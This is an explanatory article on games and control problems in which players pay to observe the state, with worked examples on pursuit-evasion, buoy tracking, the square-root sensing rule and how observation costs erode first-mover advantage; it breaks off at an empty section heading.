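# Paying to observe: costly information in dynamic games

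## What is a game with costly observation?

A game with costly observation is one in which several players act over time, each player's result depends on what the others do, and a player must give something up to observe the current state of the game. Control engineers study such games because sensors use power and radio links use bandwidth, and economists study them because research, audits and monitoring cost money. Most models of dynamic games avoid the problem by assuming that players either see everything for free or see only the starting position.

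Take a pursuer that chases an evader across open water at night. The pursuer has a radar, and Huang and Zhu (2021), in *A Pursuit-Evasion Differential Game with Strategic Information Acquisition*, point out that a single radar measurement can take megawatts of power. So the pursuer cannot leave the radar on. Between sweeps it steers by its last fix and a guess about where the evader has gone since. At every moment it has two decisions to make, how to steer and whether to look. (In Huang and Zhu's version a sweep also shows the evader where the pursuer is, a complication that can wait.)

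### The basic terms

The *state* is the set of facts that determine current payoffs and how the game can continue, here the positions and speeds of the two boats. An *action* is anything a player does, such as turning the rudder. An *observation* is an action that gives a player data about the state or another player's past action, such as a radar sweep, and the *observation cost* is what the player gives up for it. A *belief* is the set of probabilities a player assigns to things they cannot see, such as a 90% chance that the evader is north of the buoy.

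A *strategy* is a complete rule for what a player does, given what it knows. In these games it has two parts, a control strategy, such as "Head for the point where the evader should be in five minutes", and an observation strategy, such as "Sweep whenever the last fix is more than ten minutes old".

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Two ships that meet head-on in a channel are in equilibrium if both steer to starboard, since either would cause a collision by steering to port instead. They are also in equilibrium if both steer to port.

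Some Nash equilibria depend on threats that nobody would carry out. Suppose the evader threatens to ram any pursuer that comes close, which would sink both boats. If the pursuer believes this and keeps away, the threat is never tested and neither player gains by deviating. But if the pursuer did come close, the evader would do better not to ram. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* excludes such threats by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. This requirement excludes less when players have private information, because a subgame can start only at a point where everybody knows the history that matters, and there may be few such points. Theorists then have to specify the players' beliefs as well as their strategies.

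A *mixed strategy* chooses at random between actions with set probabilities. The standard example is matching pennies, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) also uses. Two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. A player will lose if the opponent can predict their choice, so in equilibrium each shows heads half the time.

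### Why beliefs must cover what the others know

A navigator tracking an iceberg needs only a belief about the iceberg, but a pursuer tracking an evader needs more, because the evader steers by what it thinks the pursuer knows. Suppose the pursuer swept its radar a minute ago and the evader's receiver picked up the pulse. The evader now has a reason to turn, because the pursuer will head for wherever the old course leads. A pursuer who knows that the evader heard the pulse should expect the turn, and one who knows that the evader missed it should expect the old course. The pursuer's best heading therefore differs between the two cases, even though its radar screen showed the same thing in both.

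According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, players in a game have beliefs about each other's choices and information, and what I expect from you depends on what I think you expect from me. When measurements are private, these beliefs can nest many levels deep. The pursuer acts on its estimate of the evader's position, so the evader needs an estimate of that estimate, the pursuer needs an estimate of the evader's, and so on. Aggarwal, Başar and Maity (2024) note in *Best Response Strategies for Asymmetric Sensing in Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* that partial observation often turns an otherwise manageable game into an infinite-dimensional problem, even when the players observe continuously.

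### The linear-quadratic-Gaussian game

Much of the control literature on costly observation works with one family of games, linear-quadratic-Gaussian or LQG games, because formulas exist for their equilibria. A chase along a line has all the parts. Let x be the gap between the boats. In each period the pursuer closes the gap by p, the evader opens it by e, and wind and current add a random shove w:

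x(t+1) = x(t) − p(t) + e(t) + w(t)

The dynamics are linear, meaning that the next state is a weighted sum of the present state, the actions and the noise, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The costs are quadratic. In each period the pursuer pays x² + p² − 10e² and the evader receives the same amount, so the game is *zero-sum*. The same effort costs the evader ten times as much as the pursuer. The game lasts three moves, with a final charge of x² after the last.

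Suppose now that both players see the exact gap at each look and nothing in between. Between looks, their shared estimate accounts for their planned moves but not the shoves. The *error variance*, the expected squared distance between the true gap and the estimate, is therefore 0 at the look, 1 a period later, then 2, then 3, until another look resets it to 0. If the dynamics also stretched every gap by a tenth per period, the variance would be 1, 2.21 and 3.67 in the three periods after a look, since each period would multiply the old variance by 1.1² and add 1.

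How hard should each side steer? The way to find out is to start at the end. Let K(t) be the weight for which a known gap x at time t will cost the pursuer K(t)x² from then on, leaving noise aside. After the last move only the final charge is left, so K(3) = 1. One step earlier, each player chooses its best reply to the other with that weight in mind, and some algebra gives

K(t) = 1 + K(t+1) / (1 + 0.9 K(t+1))

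where 0.9 is the pursuer's advantage in cheap effort, 1 − 1/10. Working backwards, K(2) = 1.53, K(1) = 1.64 and K(0) = 1.66. This backward recursion is the *Riccati equation* of the game. The steering rules follow from it: the pursuer closes a share K(t) − 1 of the estimated gap, so 66% on the first move, 64% on the second and 53% on the last, and the evader opens a tenth as much.

The recursion does not depend on when anyone looks. Maity, Anastasopoulos and Baras (2017), in *Linear Quadratic Games with Costly Measurements*, proved this for a two-player game of the same type, with many dimensions and separate costs for each player. Whatever their observation strategies, the players can compute the steering weights before the game starts and then apply them to the current estimate. Huang and Zhu found the same separation in a *differential game*, which runs in continuous time. The choice of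 when to look then depends only on error variance. But both results are for games in which the players share every measurement. Huang and Zhu also require the pursuer to be the more manoeuvrable player, since otherwise the cost can become infinite in finite time.

### Open-loop and feedback play

An *information structure* is the rule that specifies what each player knows and when. In *open-loop* play, every player sees only the starting state, so it commits to a whole sequence of actions in advance. In *feedback* play, every player sees the current state at every step, at no cost. *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (S K, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) treats these as the two canonical extremes.

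In the chase, if the pursuer never looks after the start, noise adds the error variances 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 to its expected cost. With a free look after every move, each shove adds only the Riccati weight at the time it lands, for a total of 1.64 + 1.53 + 1 = 4.17. A single look after the first move gives 1.64 + 1 + 2 = 4.64. The first look therefore saves the pursuer 1.36, and a second look, after the second move, saves another 0.47. At a fee of 1 per look, the pursuer would buy only the first.

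Costly observation therefore falls between the two benchmarks. Huang and Zhu explain that between looks, the players play open-loop from the last position they saw. The whole game is open-loop if nobody ever looks and a feedback game if somebody looks at every instant. Maity and Baras similarly note in *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games under Asymmetric Value of Information* that players who cannot see the state continuously would have only open-loop strategies if they could not take measurements on demand.

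In the chase, the benchmarks differ only in how well the players keep up with noise. Gupta, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *More Information is Not Always Better*, cite a standard result for zero-sum linear-quadratic games without noise: if each benchmark has a unique equilibrium, both equilibria produce the same path. Under feedback, a player could try to shift the opponent's next action by changing the state. But that action already minimizes the opponent's cost, so a small shift has no first-order effect on that cost or, because the game is zero-sum, on the player's own.

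The argument fails when interests partly coincide. Suppose two towns share a lake with 10 units of pollution and have two periods to clean it. Each town's cost is the sum of the squares of the amounts it removes in each period, plus the square of the pollution that remains at the end. Under open-loop play, each town removes 2 units per period, 2 units remain, and each town's cost is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. Under feedback play, each town removes only 1.54 units in the first period because it knows the other town will see a dirtier lake and clean up part of the difference. Each then removes 2.31 units in the second period, 2.31 units remain, and each town's cost is 13.0.

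So free sight of the lake leaves both towns worse off. Under open-loop play, each town could already work out the pollution level from the plan, because there was no noise. Measurement adds the ability to respond when a town departs from the plan, and the prospect of that response weakens the incentive to clean early. Gupta and colleagues report that the two equilibria often differ greatly in games that are not zero-sum. *Prices of Anarchy, Information, and Cooperation in Differential Games* (2011) calls the comparison of performance across the two information structures the price of information. Free observation is therefore a benchmark, but players can do better without it.

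Other games have an intermediate information structure but no price for observing. S K and colleagues compute equilibria for games in which each player sees some of the others at some times, assuming that everyone knows from the start who sees whom and when. In a game with costly observation, the players determine this pattern through their purchases.

### Four modelling choices

Two models with the same dynamics can behave very differently depending on who pays for an observation, who receives the data, whether the other players see that the purchase was made (*overt*) or do not (*covert*), and what form the price takes. Three of the papers above differ in these respects, and *Communication and Control Co-design in Non-cooperative Games* (Aggarwal, Başar and Maity, 2025) does too. In that paper, each player is a team of a scheduler, which sees the state, and a remote controller, which sees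 it only when the scheduler pays to send it.

| Model | Who pays | Who receives the data | Purchase | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maity and colleagues | Both players, who must both agree | Both | Overt | Fee per look |
| Huang and Zhu | The player who looks | Both | Overt | Fee per look |
| Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025 | The player who looks; the other may also gain or lose | Only the player who looks | Overt | Fee per look |
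| Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024 | The one player with limited sensing | Only that player | Covert | Budget of looks |

Players may have unequal rights to buy information. *Strategic Communication under Threat* (2025) mentions pursuit games in which only the disadvantaged player can request a costly observation. Its own model drops the zero-sum assumption and gives the pursuer and evader separate payoffs. The number of players can also be very large. *Mean field games with option to buy information* (2026) models a population in which anyone may pay to learn a hidden state, and the population divides into informed and uninformed players.

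How hard the game is to solve depends heavily on who receives the data. In their 2024 paper, Aggarwal and colleagues describe two earlier models. In one, the opponent also saw every measurement, so choosing when to look became a joint optimization problem for the two players rather than a contest. In the other, each player kept its measurements private. The researchers could still derive equilibrium control strategies, but the equilibrium looking times were intractable.

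When the opponent can tell that a player has made an observation, its beliefs change even if the data stay private. In the 2025 model of Aggarwal and colleagues, each player knows when the other looked but not what it saw, much like the evader who hears the pulse. In their 2024 model, the opponent doesn't know when the sensing-limited player looks or how many looks it is allowed. Without knowing that limit, the opponent cannot work out how to exploit the other player's limited sensing, and a wrong guess could leave it worse off than its usual strategy would. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore assume that the opponent keeps to its usual strategy, so they solve for one player's best response and not a full equilibrium.

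A fee per look is subtracted directly from the player's payoff. Under a budget, such as the cap on the average number of looks in the 2024 model, taking one look means giving up another. Economists often make the cost depend on the amount or precision of information instead, as in *An Empirical Framework for Discrete Games with Costly Information Acquisition* (2025), where players maximize expected payoff minus an information cost.

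With fees, unlike budgets, a zero-sum chase is no longer strictly zero-sum. The power that the pursuer uses on radar is a loss to the pursuer but no gain to the evader. Aggarwal and colleagues point out that the game stays zero-sum only if each player receives whatever the other pays to observe. They also show that this matters little in their model, because adjusting each player's objective by terms that its own strategy does not affect gives an equivalent zero-sum game.

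## When should a single decision-maker pay to look?

Without an opponent, a paid look has one use: it improves the decision-maker's own estimate. Suppose a harbour office has to keep track of a buoy that has broken loose and drifts up and down the coast. Its position follows a *random walk*,

x(t+1) = x(t) + w(t)

where the shove w has mean 0 and variance 1 in every period. The office loses the square of its error in each period, and for a fee of 8 it can buy a satellite fix that shows exactly where the buoy is. How often should it buy one?

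### The square-root rule

As in the chase, the error variance is 0 just after an exact fix and then rises by 1 per period until the next one. Every interval between looks therefore starts with the same error variance, however large the error was before the fix.

If the office looks every n periods, the error variances within one interval are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n − 1, which sum to n(n − 1)/2. Spreading that sum and one fee over the n periods gives

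average cost per period = (n − 1)/2 + 8/n

| Periods between looks | Cost of error | Fees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.67 | 3.67 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 16 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 8 |

The office should look every 4 periods, at a cost of 3.5. Looking every 3 or 5 periods would cost less than 5% more, but looking every period would cost as much as looking every 16.

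For other numbers, let q be the weight on squared error, s the noise variance per period and c the fee. The average cost is then qs(n − 1)/2 + c/n. Its slope in n is qs/2 − c/n², which is zero at

n = √(2c / qs)

With c = 8 and q = s = 1, this is √16 = 4. The interval has to be a whole number, and the exact condition for n to be best is that 2c/qs lies between n(n − 1) and n(n + 1). So 4 is right for any fee from 6 to 10. Below a fee of qs, here 1, the office should look every period, just as it would if looking were free. Above that, a fourfold fee roughly doubles the interval. (Shopkeepers use a formula of the same form to decide how much stock to order at a time, with a delivery charge in place of the fee.)

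The office can also find the answer one period at a time, by waiting as long as the next period's error would cost less than the average cost per period so far. After three periods the average is 3.67 and the next error would cost 3, so the office waits. After four, the average is 3.5 and the next error would cost 4, so it looks.

Spacing the looks evenly also lowers the total error cost. Two intervals of 4 periods have a total error cost of 6 + 6 = 12, while intervals of 2 and 6 periods have a total of 1 + 15 = 16 for the same number of looks. An office with a budget of one look per four periods, instead of a fee, would therefore follow the same timetable. The office loses nothing by being predictable, because a buoy does not react to the timetable as a person under inspection could.

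### Why steering and looking separate

Suppose a captain wants to hold a ship over a wreck, which, unlike tracking a buoy, requires steering. In each period the engines move the ship by u(t), and wind and current move it by w(t), so its position relative to the wreck follows x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t). The cost per period is x² + u². This is a one-player LQG problem.

The ship's true position x is the captain's estimate plus an error, and the expected value of x² is the square of the estimate plus the variance of the error. The captain knows what the engines did, so an engine order shifts the ship and the estimate by the same distance and does not change the error. A look makes the estimate jump, but the jump averages zero and its size does not depend on the engine orders, so it adds a constant to the expected cost and does not change the best order.

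The steering rule therefore comes from the Riccati equation alone. On a long voyage the weight settles at 1.62, and the captain closes 62% of the estimated gap each period, whether a fix costs nothing or 800.

The error weight measures what the captain loses by responding late. If a shove goes unseen for one period, the ship sits off position for one period longer, and then the captain deals with it exactly as before. The loss is one extra period of x², so the error weight is 1, and it would still be 1 if fuel cost ten times as much. The captain should look every 4 periods, like the harbour office. The total cost is 5.12 per period, of which 1.62 would remain even if fixes were free, 1.5 comes from steering on old fixes and 2 goes on fees.

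In *Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems with Costly Observations*, Wu and Arapostathis (2005) proved this separation for systems with many dimensions and a choice of noisy sensors.

Since nothing random affects the error variance, the captain can draw up the timetable of looks before leaving port. Huang and Zhu (2020), in *Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Control with Costly Measurements*, proved that over an unlimited horizon the best timetable is periodic and does not depend on what the looks show. Finding the ship far off position gives the captain no reason to check again sooner, because the next fix is valuable only for the shoves that arrive after this one, and those have the same variance wherever the ship is.

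### How control engineers reached this result

The first models limited the number of observations instead of charging for each one. Huang and Zhu recount that in 1964 Harold Kushner studied a one-dimensional linear-quadratic problem in which the controller could take only a given number of measurements before a deadline and had to choose when to take them.

Two years later, a group at the Stanford Research Institute studied the question for NASA, which wanted control systems for space vehicles. *Research on the Design of Adaptive Control Systems* (Peschon, Dressler and colleagues, 1966) introduced measurement adaptive systems, in which the controller adapts the inputs to the sensors. Engineers already had controllers that adapted the inputs to the machine. The researchers treated information as a resource the controller could manage. Three of them then published the journal version, *Optimal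 control of measurement subsystems* (Meier, Peschon and Dressler, 1967), in which the controller acts on both the machine and its measuring equipment.

In *Optimal Measurement Strategies for Linear Stochastic Systems*, Athans (1971) cited some earlier work on control problems with costly observations and considered a controller that has several noisy sensors, each with its own price, but can use only one at a time. His examples included a spacecraft with a single telemetry link and a radar that must choose which waveform to send at a ballistic target. For any given schedule of sensors, the error variance follows a known equation, so Athans could turn the noisy problem into one without randomness. The best schedule can therefore be computed before the first measurement arrives.

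Athans's aim was prediction, but Cooper and Nahi (1971), in *An optimal stochastic control problem with observation cost*, studied a control problem with an observation charge that is either on or off in each period. They solved for the control and observation strategies together by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last period. Sauer and Melsa (1974), in *Stochastic control with continuously variable observation costs*, confirmed for a related problem that observation costs do not change the optimal control.

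With a fixed deadline, the value of a look depends on how much time is left to use it, so the earlier finite-horizon models needed a numerical search for the best timetable. Huang and Zhu removed the deadline. The time left then no longer affects the value of a look, and they could write down an explicit condition for the best interval between looks.

### When errors grow or fade on their own

The square-root rule assumes that an old error stays the same size, which is not true in many systems. If the dynamics multiply every error by a factor a in each period, an old error grows when a is above 1 and shrinks when a is below 1.

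Huang and Zhu's condition covers these cases and works like a running total that the controller resets at each look. Without discounting, the kth period after a look adds k × a^(2(k−1)) times the error weight and the noise variance. The controller looks again as soon as the total exceeds the fee. For the buoy, a is 1 and the total runs 1, 3, 6, 10, so it passes the fee of 8 in the fourth period.

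The ship's error weight also changes, because an uncorrected gap now grows or shrinks over time. If every gap grows by a tenth per period, the weight rises from 1 to 1.37 and the captain should look every 3 periods. If every gap shrinks by a tenth, the weight falls to 0.72 and the captain should look every 7 periods. With shrinking gaps, the error variance levels off at about 5.3 even if nobody ever looks. This limits how much a look can save, so the captain should never look if the fee is above about 20.

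Huang and Zhu computed larger examples, with three state variables and a discount factor of 0.95 per period. In the first system, errors can grow by about 36% per period. At a fee of 10, the best plan is to look every 6 periods. This raises the cost of control by 4.25% compared with free observation (from 169.45 to 176.65), but cuts the discounted fees from 190, the total for looking every period, to about 28. The best interval is 8 periods at a fee of 50 and 10 periods at a fee of 300. Raising the fee thirtyfold therefore less than doubles the interval, whereas the square-root rule would multiply it by about five and a half. The interval grows slowly because errors compound, so even a very high fee does not justify waiting much longer to look.

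In the second system, errors fade by only about 2% per period, and the best plan is never to look if the fee is 6.43 or higher.

### Noisy looks

Real sensors are seldom exact. A given sensor helps more when the current estimate is worse. If the error variance before a look is W and the sensor's noise has variance v, the best combination of the old estimate and the new reading has error variance Wv/(W + v). With v = 1, a look reduces a variance of 4 by 3.2, to 0.8, but reduces a variance of 1 by only 0.5.

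This suggests a threshold rule, and Wu and Arapostathis reported one for one-dimensional systems. A controller with a cheap, rough sensor and an expensive, accurate one should use the cheap sensor until the error variance reaches a threshold, then pay for the accurate one. The threshold falls as the controller gives more weight to the future, so the controller buys accurate readings more often. Wu and Arapostathis omitted the proof for lack of space. *Optimal Policies for Observing Time Series and Related Restless Bandit Problems* (2017) proves a threshold rule for a one-dimensional LQG problem of this kind.

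When the state has several dimensions, the controller also has to decide what to observe. Suppose two quantities each double every period, and each of two sensors measures only one of them. A controller that always uses the same sensor will lose track of the other quantity, but one that alternates keeps its estimation errors for both bounded. Ranking the sensors by accuracy or price isn't enough to choose between them, because the value of each depends on when the controller last used the other.

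### When actions affect what a look can reveal

Separation holds because the captain's engine orders do not change the estimation error, but many other actions do. Suppose a drone photographs a target whose estimated position has error variance 4, and the camera's noise variance equals the square of the drone's height. A photograph from a height of 2 reduces the error variance to 4 × 4/8 = 2, while one from a height of 1 reduces it to 4 × 1/5 = 0.8. Flying lower is therefore worth 1.2 times the error weight, even if it does not otherwise help the mission. A pilot who planned the best flight path for a known target and then flew it using estimates would miss this benefit.

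Kreidl (2025), in *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information*, a 2002 term paper posted in 2025, analyses small problems in which controls also affect future measurements. He starts with a doctor who can treat a patient at once or order tests first. Treatment may be risky if the diagnosis is wrong, but with some symptoms waiting is riskier. In one worked example, an operator can repair a machine or pay to diagnose it. In principle, dynamic programming solves all such problems and balances sensing against acting without any special provision. However, it has to consider every belief the decision-maker might hold, which Kreidl notes is usually too much to compute.

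### When the action is frozen between looks

Unlike the captain, who can keep changing the engine orders between fixes, a doctor often cannot change a prescription without a new test. Reisinger and Tam (2023) study the doctor's situation in *Markov decision processes with observation costs*. A *Markov decision process* is a model in which the probabilities of the next state are known and depend only on the present state and action. In their version, the controller chooses in each period whether to pay for an exact observation. If it pays, it may also choose a new action. If it doesn't, the old action continues, and the controller doesn't see the rewards as they accumulate.

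Here a look gives the controller both information and the chance to change its action, so observation and control can't be treated as separate problems. Holding the action fixed between looks keeps the problem small, because the controller's belief then depends only on the state it last saw, the action it chose at that point and the time since. If the action could change freely between looks, the controller would have to optimize over action sequences of unlimited length. Reisinger and Tam note that few researchers have attempted this outside the LQG case.

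Their simplest example is a maintenance problem. A machine earns 1 per period while its setting matches its condition. The match can break in any period, and it then stays broken until the operator inspects and resets the machine. If the chance of a break is 10% per period, expected earnings in the periods after an inspection are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66 and so on. With an inspection fee of 1 and no discounting, the best interval is 5 periods, which earns an average of 0.62 per period. The square-root rule gives a similar interval, √(2 × 1/0.1) ≈ 4.5, because the expected loss at first grows by about 0.1 per period. An inspection adds at most 10 to total expected earnings, so the operator should never inspect if the fee is above 10.

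In another example, the controller picks the direction in which a random walk drifts and earns most when the walk is near zero. The best waiting time now depends on what the last look showed. If the walk was far from zero, the right direction is toward zero, and the controller has no need to look again until the walk could have crossed it, even if looking is free.

In a model of HIV treatment that Reisinger and Tam adapted from earlier work, a test can stop being worth buying if the controller waits too long. The model has two treatments and four strains of the virus, each at one of four levels, and every period is a day. For a patient in stable condition on the right treatment, the controller should pay for a test once 15 days have passed since the last one. For an untreated patient in worse condition, it should test at once, but only if the last test was no more than 53 days ago. After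 that, the patient has probably died, and the expected benefit of a test no longer covers its price. This differs from the one-dimensional LQG problem, where an observation worth buying today would still be worth buying tomorrow.

### Learning the dynamics while paying to look

In all these models the decision-maker knows how the system behaves and is unsure only about its current state. *Reinforcement learning*, in which a program improves its strategy by trial and error, drops that assumption. Reisinger and Tam list some early work that adds observation costs to reinforcement learning. In a 2020 paper by Bellinger and colleagues, the program is designed to limit what it spends on measurements. In another 2020 paper, by Krueger and colleagues, the program has to pay to see its reward.

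Reisinger and Tam take a smaller step. They return to the random walk but hide one number from the controller, the probability that the action "up" moves the walk up. The true value is 0.3, so the action usually has the opposite effect. The controller starts with a prior belief about this number and updates it by Bayes' rule at each look. It has 50 periods, earns 2 whenever the walk is at zero and loses 1 whenever it is two steps away. Reisinger and Tam ran the best strategy 5,000 times for each combination of prior and fee. In the table below, the good prior has a mean of 0.29 and the misleading one has a mean of 0.71.

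| Fee per look | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average looks, good prior | 22.5 | 22.2 | 21.2 | 17.6 |
| Average looks, misleading prior | 19.2 | 17.3 | 11.2 | 3.3 |
| Average profit, good prior | 20.6 | 17.2 | 11.3 | 6.0 |
| Average profit, misleading prior | 10.6 | 7.6 | 1.8 | −0.8 |

With a good prior, the number of looks hardly changes until the fee reaches 0.75, but with the misleading prior it falls sharply. The two priors are mirror images, one as confident that "up" means up as the other is that it means down, so the first look seems equally worthwhile under both. The drop therefore cannot be because the misled controller expects less from looking at the outset.

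The difference must come from what the early looks show. Under the misleading prior, they contradict the controller's expectations and probably push its belief towards one half. At exactly one half, the two actions would have the same effect, so there would be no point in paying to choose between them. When the fee is low, the controller keeps looking and finds out that the action works in reverse. At a fee of 0.75, it mostly stops looking after about three looks, while it still believes that it has little influence over the walk.

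## What does a small price for looking do to the advantage of moving first?

An opponent, unlike a buoy, may choose a different move if they expect to be watched, so looking can affect the state of play as well as the estimate of it. A game with only two moves shows this.

Two bakeries supply one town. The leader bakes a large or moderate batch, and then the follower bakes a small or moderate one. The leader's large batch and the follower's small batch are labeled S, after the economist Stackelberg, in whose model one firm chooses its output first. Both moderate batches are labeled C, after Cournot, in whose model both firms choose at once. The table gives the leader's profit, then the follower's.

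| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The follower always earns 1 more by matching the leader than by not matching. The leader earns 1 more from C than from S, whichever batch the follower bakes. So if they choose at the same time, the leader plays C, the follower matches, and each earns 4.

If the follower can see the leader's batch for free, the leader knows that the follower will match it. The leader therefore compares 5 from S with 4 from C and plays S. The follower's profit drops to 2. Economists call the leader's gain from moving first, here 1, the *value of commitment*.

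Suppose instead that the follower must pay a fee e to find out what the leader baked, and that the leader cannot tell whether the follower has paid.

### Why a follower who is sure will not pay

If the leader plays S for certain, a follower in equilibrium expects S and learns nothing by looking, so it saves the fee and plays S. But then the leader could switch to C unnoticed and earn 6, so this is not an equilibrium.

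If the leader plays C for certain, the follower again saves the fee and plays C. This time the leader has no reason to switch, because S would earn it only 3. Both playing C is the only equilibrium without randomisation, and it gives the leader 4, the same as it would earn without moving first.

The argument requires only that e is above zero, so a fee of 0.001 removes the whole advantage. Várdy (2004) showed this in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* for a class of leader-follower games with finitely many moves. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) point out in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* that the result is the same whether the follower decides whether to pay before or after the leader moves, provided that the leader cannot see the decision.

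### The equilibria in which the follower sometimes looks

Looking has value only if the leader is unpredictable. Suppose the leader plays S with probability p. A follower who doesn't look will match the more likely batch, and will be wrong whenever the leader bakes the other one. A mistake lowers the follower's payoff by 1, so a look is worth p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. The follower is willing to randomize between looking and not looking only if that value equals the fee e, which happens at p = e and p = 1 − e.

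The leader also has to be willing to randomise. If the follower looks, the leader earns 1 more from S than from C (5 against 4). If the follower doesn't look, the leader earns 1 less from S, whatever the follower bakes. The leader is therefore indifferent between S and C exactly when the follower looks half the time.

In the first mixed equilibrium, the leader plays S with probability 1 − e, and the follower looks half the time and otherwise plays S. The leader always earns 5 from S, so its average profit is 5 and the advantage of moving first is fully restored. With a fee of 0.1, the leader plays S 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time it makes the moderate batch, and the follower is equally likely to look and play C or to play S without looking. The follower averages 2.1 after fees.

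In the second equilibrium, the leader plays S with probability only e, and a follower who doesn't look plays C. The follower again looks half the time, but the leader now earns 4. The follower earns 4 − 3e, or 3.7 at a fee of 0.1, which is less than the 4 it would get if nobody randomised. The leader keeps its advantage when a follower who hasn't looked assumes the leader played S, but gets nothing from moving first when that follower assumes C.

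Both mixed equilibria require a fee below 0.5, because looking is never worth more than that. Above 0.5, only the equilibrium without looking remains.

### What sets the looking rate

In the first mixed equilibrium, the fee has no effect on how often the follower looks:

| Fee | Leader plays S | Follower looks | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 50% | 5 | 2.01 |
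| 0.1 | 90% | 50% | 5 | 2.10 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 50% | 5 | 2.25 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 50% | 5 | 2.40 |

A fortyfold increase in the fee doesn't change how often the follower looks, whereas the harbour office in the last section looked half as often when the fee quadrupled. The follower's looking rate has to keep the leader indifferent, and the leader doesn't pay the fee, so the rate depends on the leader's profits instead. If C earned the leader 8 instead of 6 against an unsuspecting follower, playing C would be more tempting, and the follower would have to look three quarters of the time.

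The fee determines the leader's behaviour instead. When looking costs more, the leader has to play C more often to make it worthwhile. If catching a moderate batch were worth 2 to the follower instead of 1, the leader could play C half as often. In general, each player's profits determine how often the *other* player does the thing in question. (Some models of repeated cooperation use the same device: a player occasionally misbehaves, which gives the partner a reason to keep checking.)

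This also explains why the follower's profit rises with the fee. The follower does better when the leader plays C, and the leader plays C more often when the fee is higher. A tax on looking would therefore benefit the follower, who pays it, as long as the total fee stayed below 0.5 and the players stayed in this equilibrium.

### Noise instead of a fee

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, first raised the idea that commitment might be this fragile. In that model, looking is free, but even slight noise in what the follower observes eliminates the advantage of moving first.

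Suppose the follower gets a free look at the leader's batch but mistakes one size for the other 10% of the time. If the leader always plays S, a follower who sees a moderate batch should conclude that it has misread the size, and play S anyway. The leader can then switch to C without changing what the follower does. So both play C, and the look is useless even though it is accurate 90% of the time.

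Randomising can restore the advantage here too. If the leader plays S 90% of the time, a batch that looks moderate to the follower is equally likely to be a real moderate one (0.1 × 0.9) or a misjudged large one (0.9 × 0.1), so the follower is willing to randomise. If it plays C 62.5% of the time when it sees a moderate batch, the leader earns 4.875 from either batch. With 1% noise, the leader earns 4.99. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium of this kind, close to the free-observation outcome when the noise is small. They concluded that Bagwell's result depends crucially on excluding mixed strategies.

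Researchers have reached different conclusions about which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a theory of equilibrium selection that leads to the mixed one. But according to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, Oechssler and Schlag studied how players might reach an equilibrium through evolution or learning and found that almost all the processes they considered led to the outcome without the first-mover advantage.

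The bakery game with a fee suggests one reason. In the equilibrium without looking, each player would do worse by switching to anything else, but in the mixed equilibrium both players are indifferent, so neither has a reason to keep to the exact probabilities the equilibrium requires. If followers look slightly less than half the time, leaders do better by always playing C.

### When the leader cannot randomise

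Real firms can usually choose from more than two quantities. Suppose the bakeries can bake any amount, the price of a loaf is 30 minus the total number baked, and each loaf costs 6 to make. If they choose at the same time, each bakes 8 and earns 64. If the follower sees the leader's batch for free, the leader bakes 12 and earns 72, and the follower bakes 6 and earns 36.

When there is a fee for looking, the leader would like its quantity to be unpredictable, but it can't make it so. Whatever the chance that the follower looks, the leader's expected profit rises to a single peak as its batch grows and then falls, so one quantity is better than all the others. The leader therefore has nothing to gain by choosing at random between quantities. The follower can work out the leader's best quantity without looking, so it doesn't pay the fee, however small, and both bake 8.

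Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, proved this for contests such as lobbying, where rivals spend money to improve their chances of a prize. The result holds even if the players can choose when to move. Morgan and Várdy note that it also applies to the quantity competition just described, and in a 2013 paper they extended it to many other standard games, including price competition.

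The advantage returns if luck, as well as the leader's decision, affects what the follower sees. Morgan and Várdy's example is the long jump. The second jumper sees how far the first one jumped, which depends on both effort and chance, so looking is informative even if the effort was entirely predictable. They showed that a small enough fee for looking leaves the value of commitment intact in such a tournament. Once the first jumper has jumped, the second finds looking worth the fee, even though they might prefer to be unable to look.

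The same thing happens in the two-batch game if the leader's oven is unreliable. Suppose that 10% of the time a planned large batch comes out moderate, or a planned moderate one comes out large. The follower then has at least a 10% chance of guessing the batch wrong, even if it is sure of the leader's plan, so a look is always worth at least 0.1. If the fee is lower than that, the follower always looks. The leader then plans a large batch and earns 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 4 = 4.9. This is the only equilibrium, so we no longer have to ask which one the players will reach.

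Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that something similar is true of nearly all real situations. A follower can rarely be certain about the leader's costs, beliefs or good sense, so it should nearly always be willing to pay something to look. They cite Maggi's work on noisy observation, in which the leader has private information that affects its own best move, and the advantage then returns even if nobody randomises. Morgan and Várdy (2013) find that the advantage also returns if players sometimes make mistakes, but make them less often when they would lose more.

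This is a good reason not to take the strongest version of the fragility result literally, but the follower's doubt has to be large enough to justify the fee. In the two-batch game, a follower who thinks there is a 1% chance of a surprise will pay at most 0.01 to look, so at a fee of 0.05 it behaves much as if it were certain.

### What happened in the laboratory

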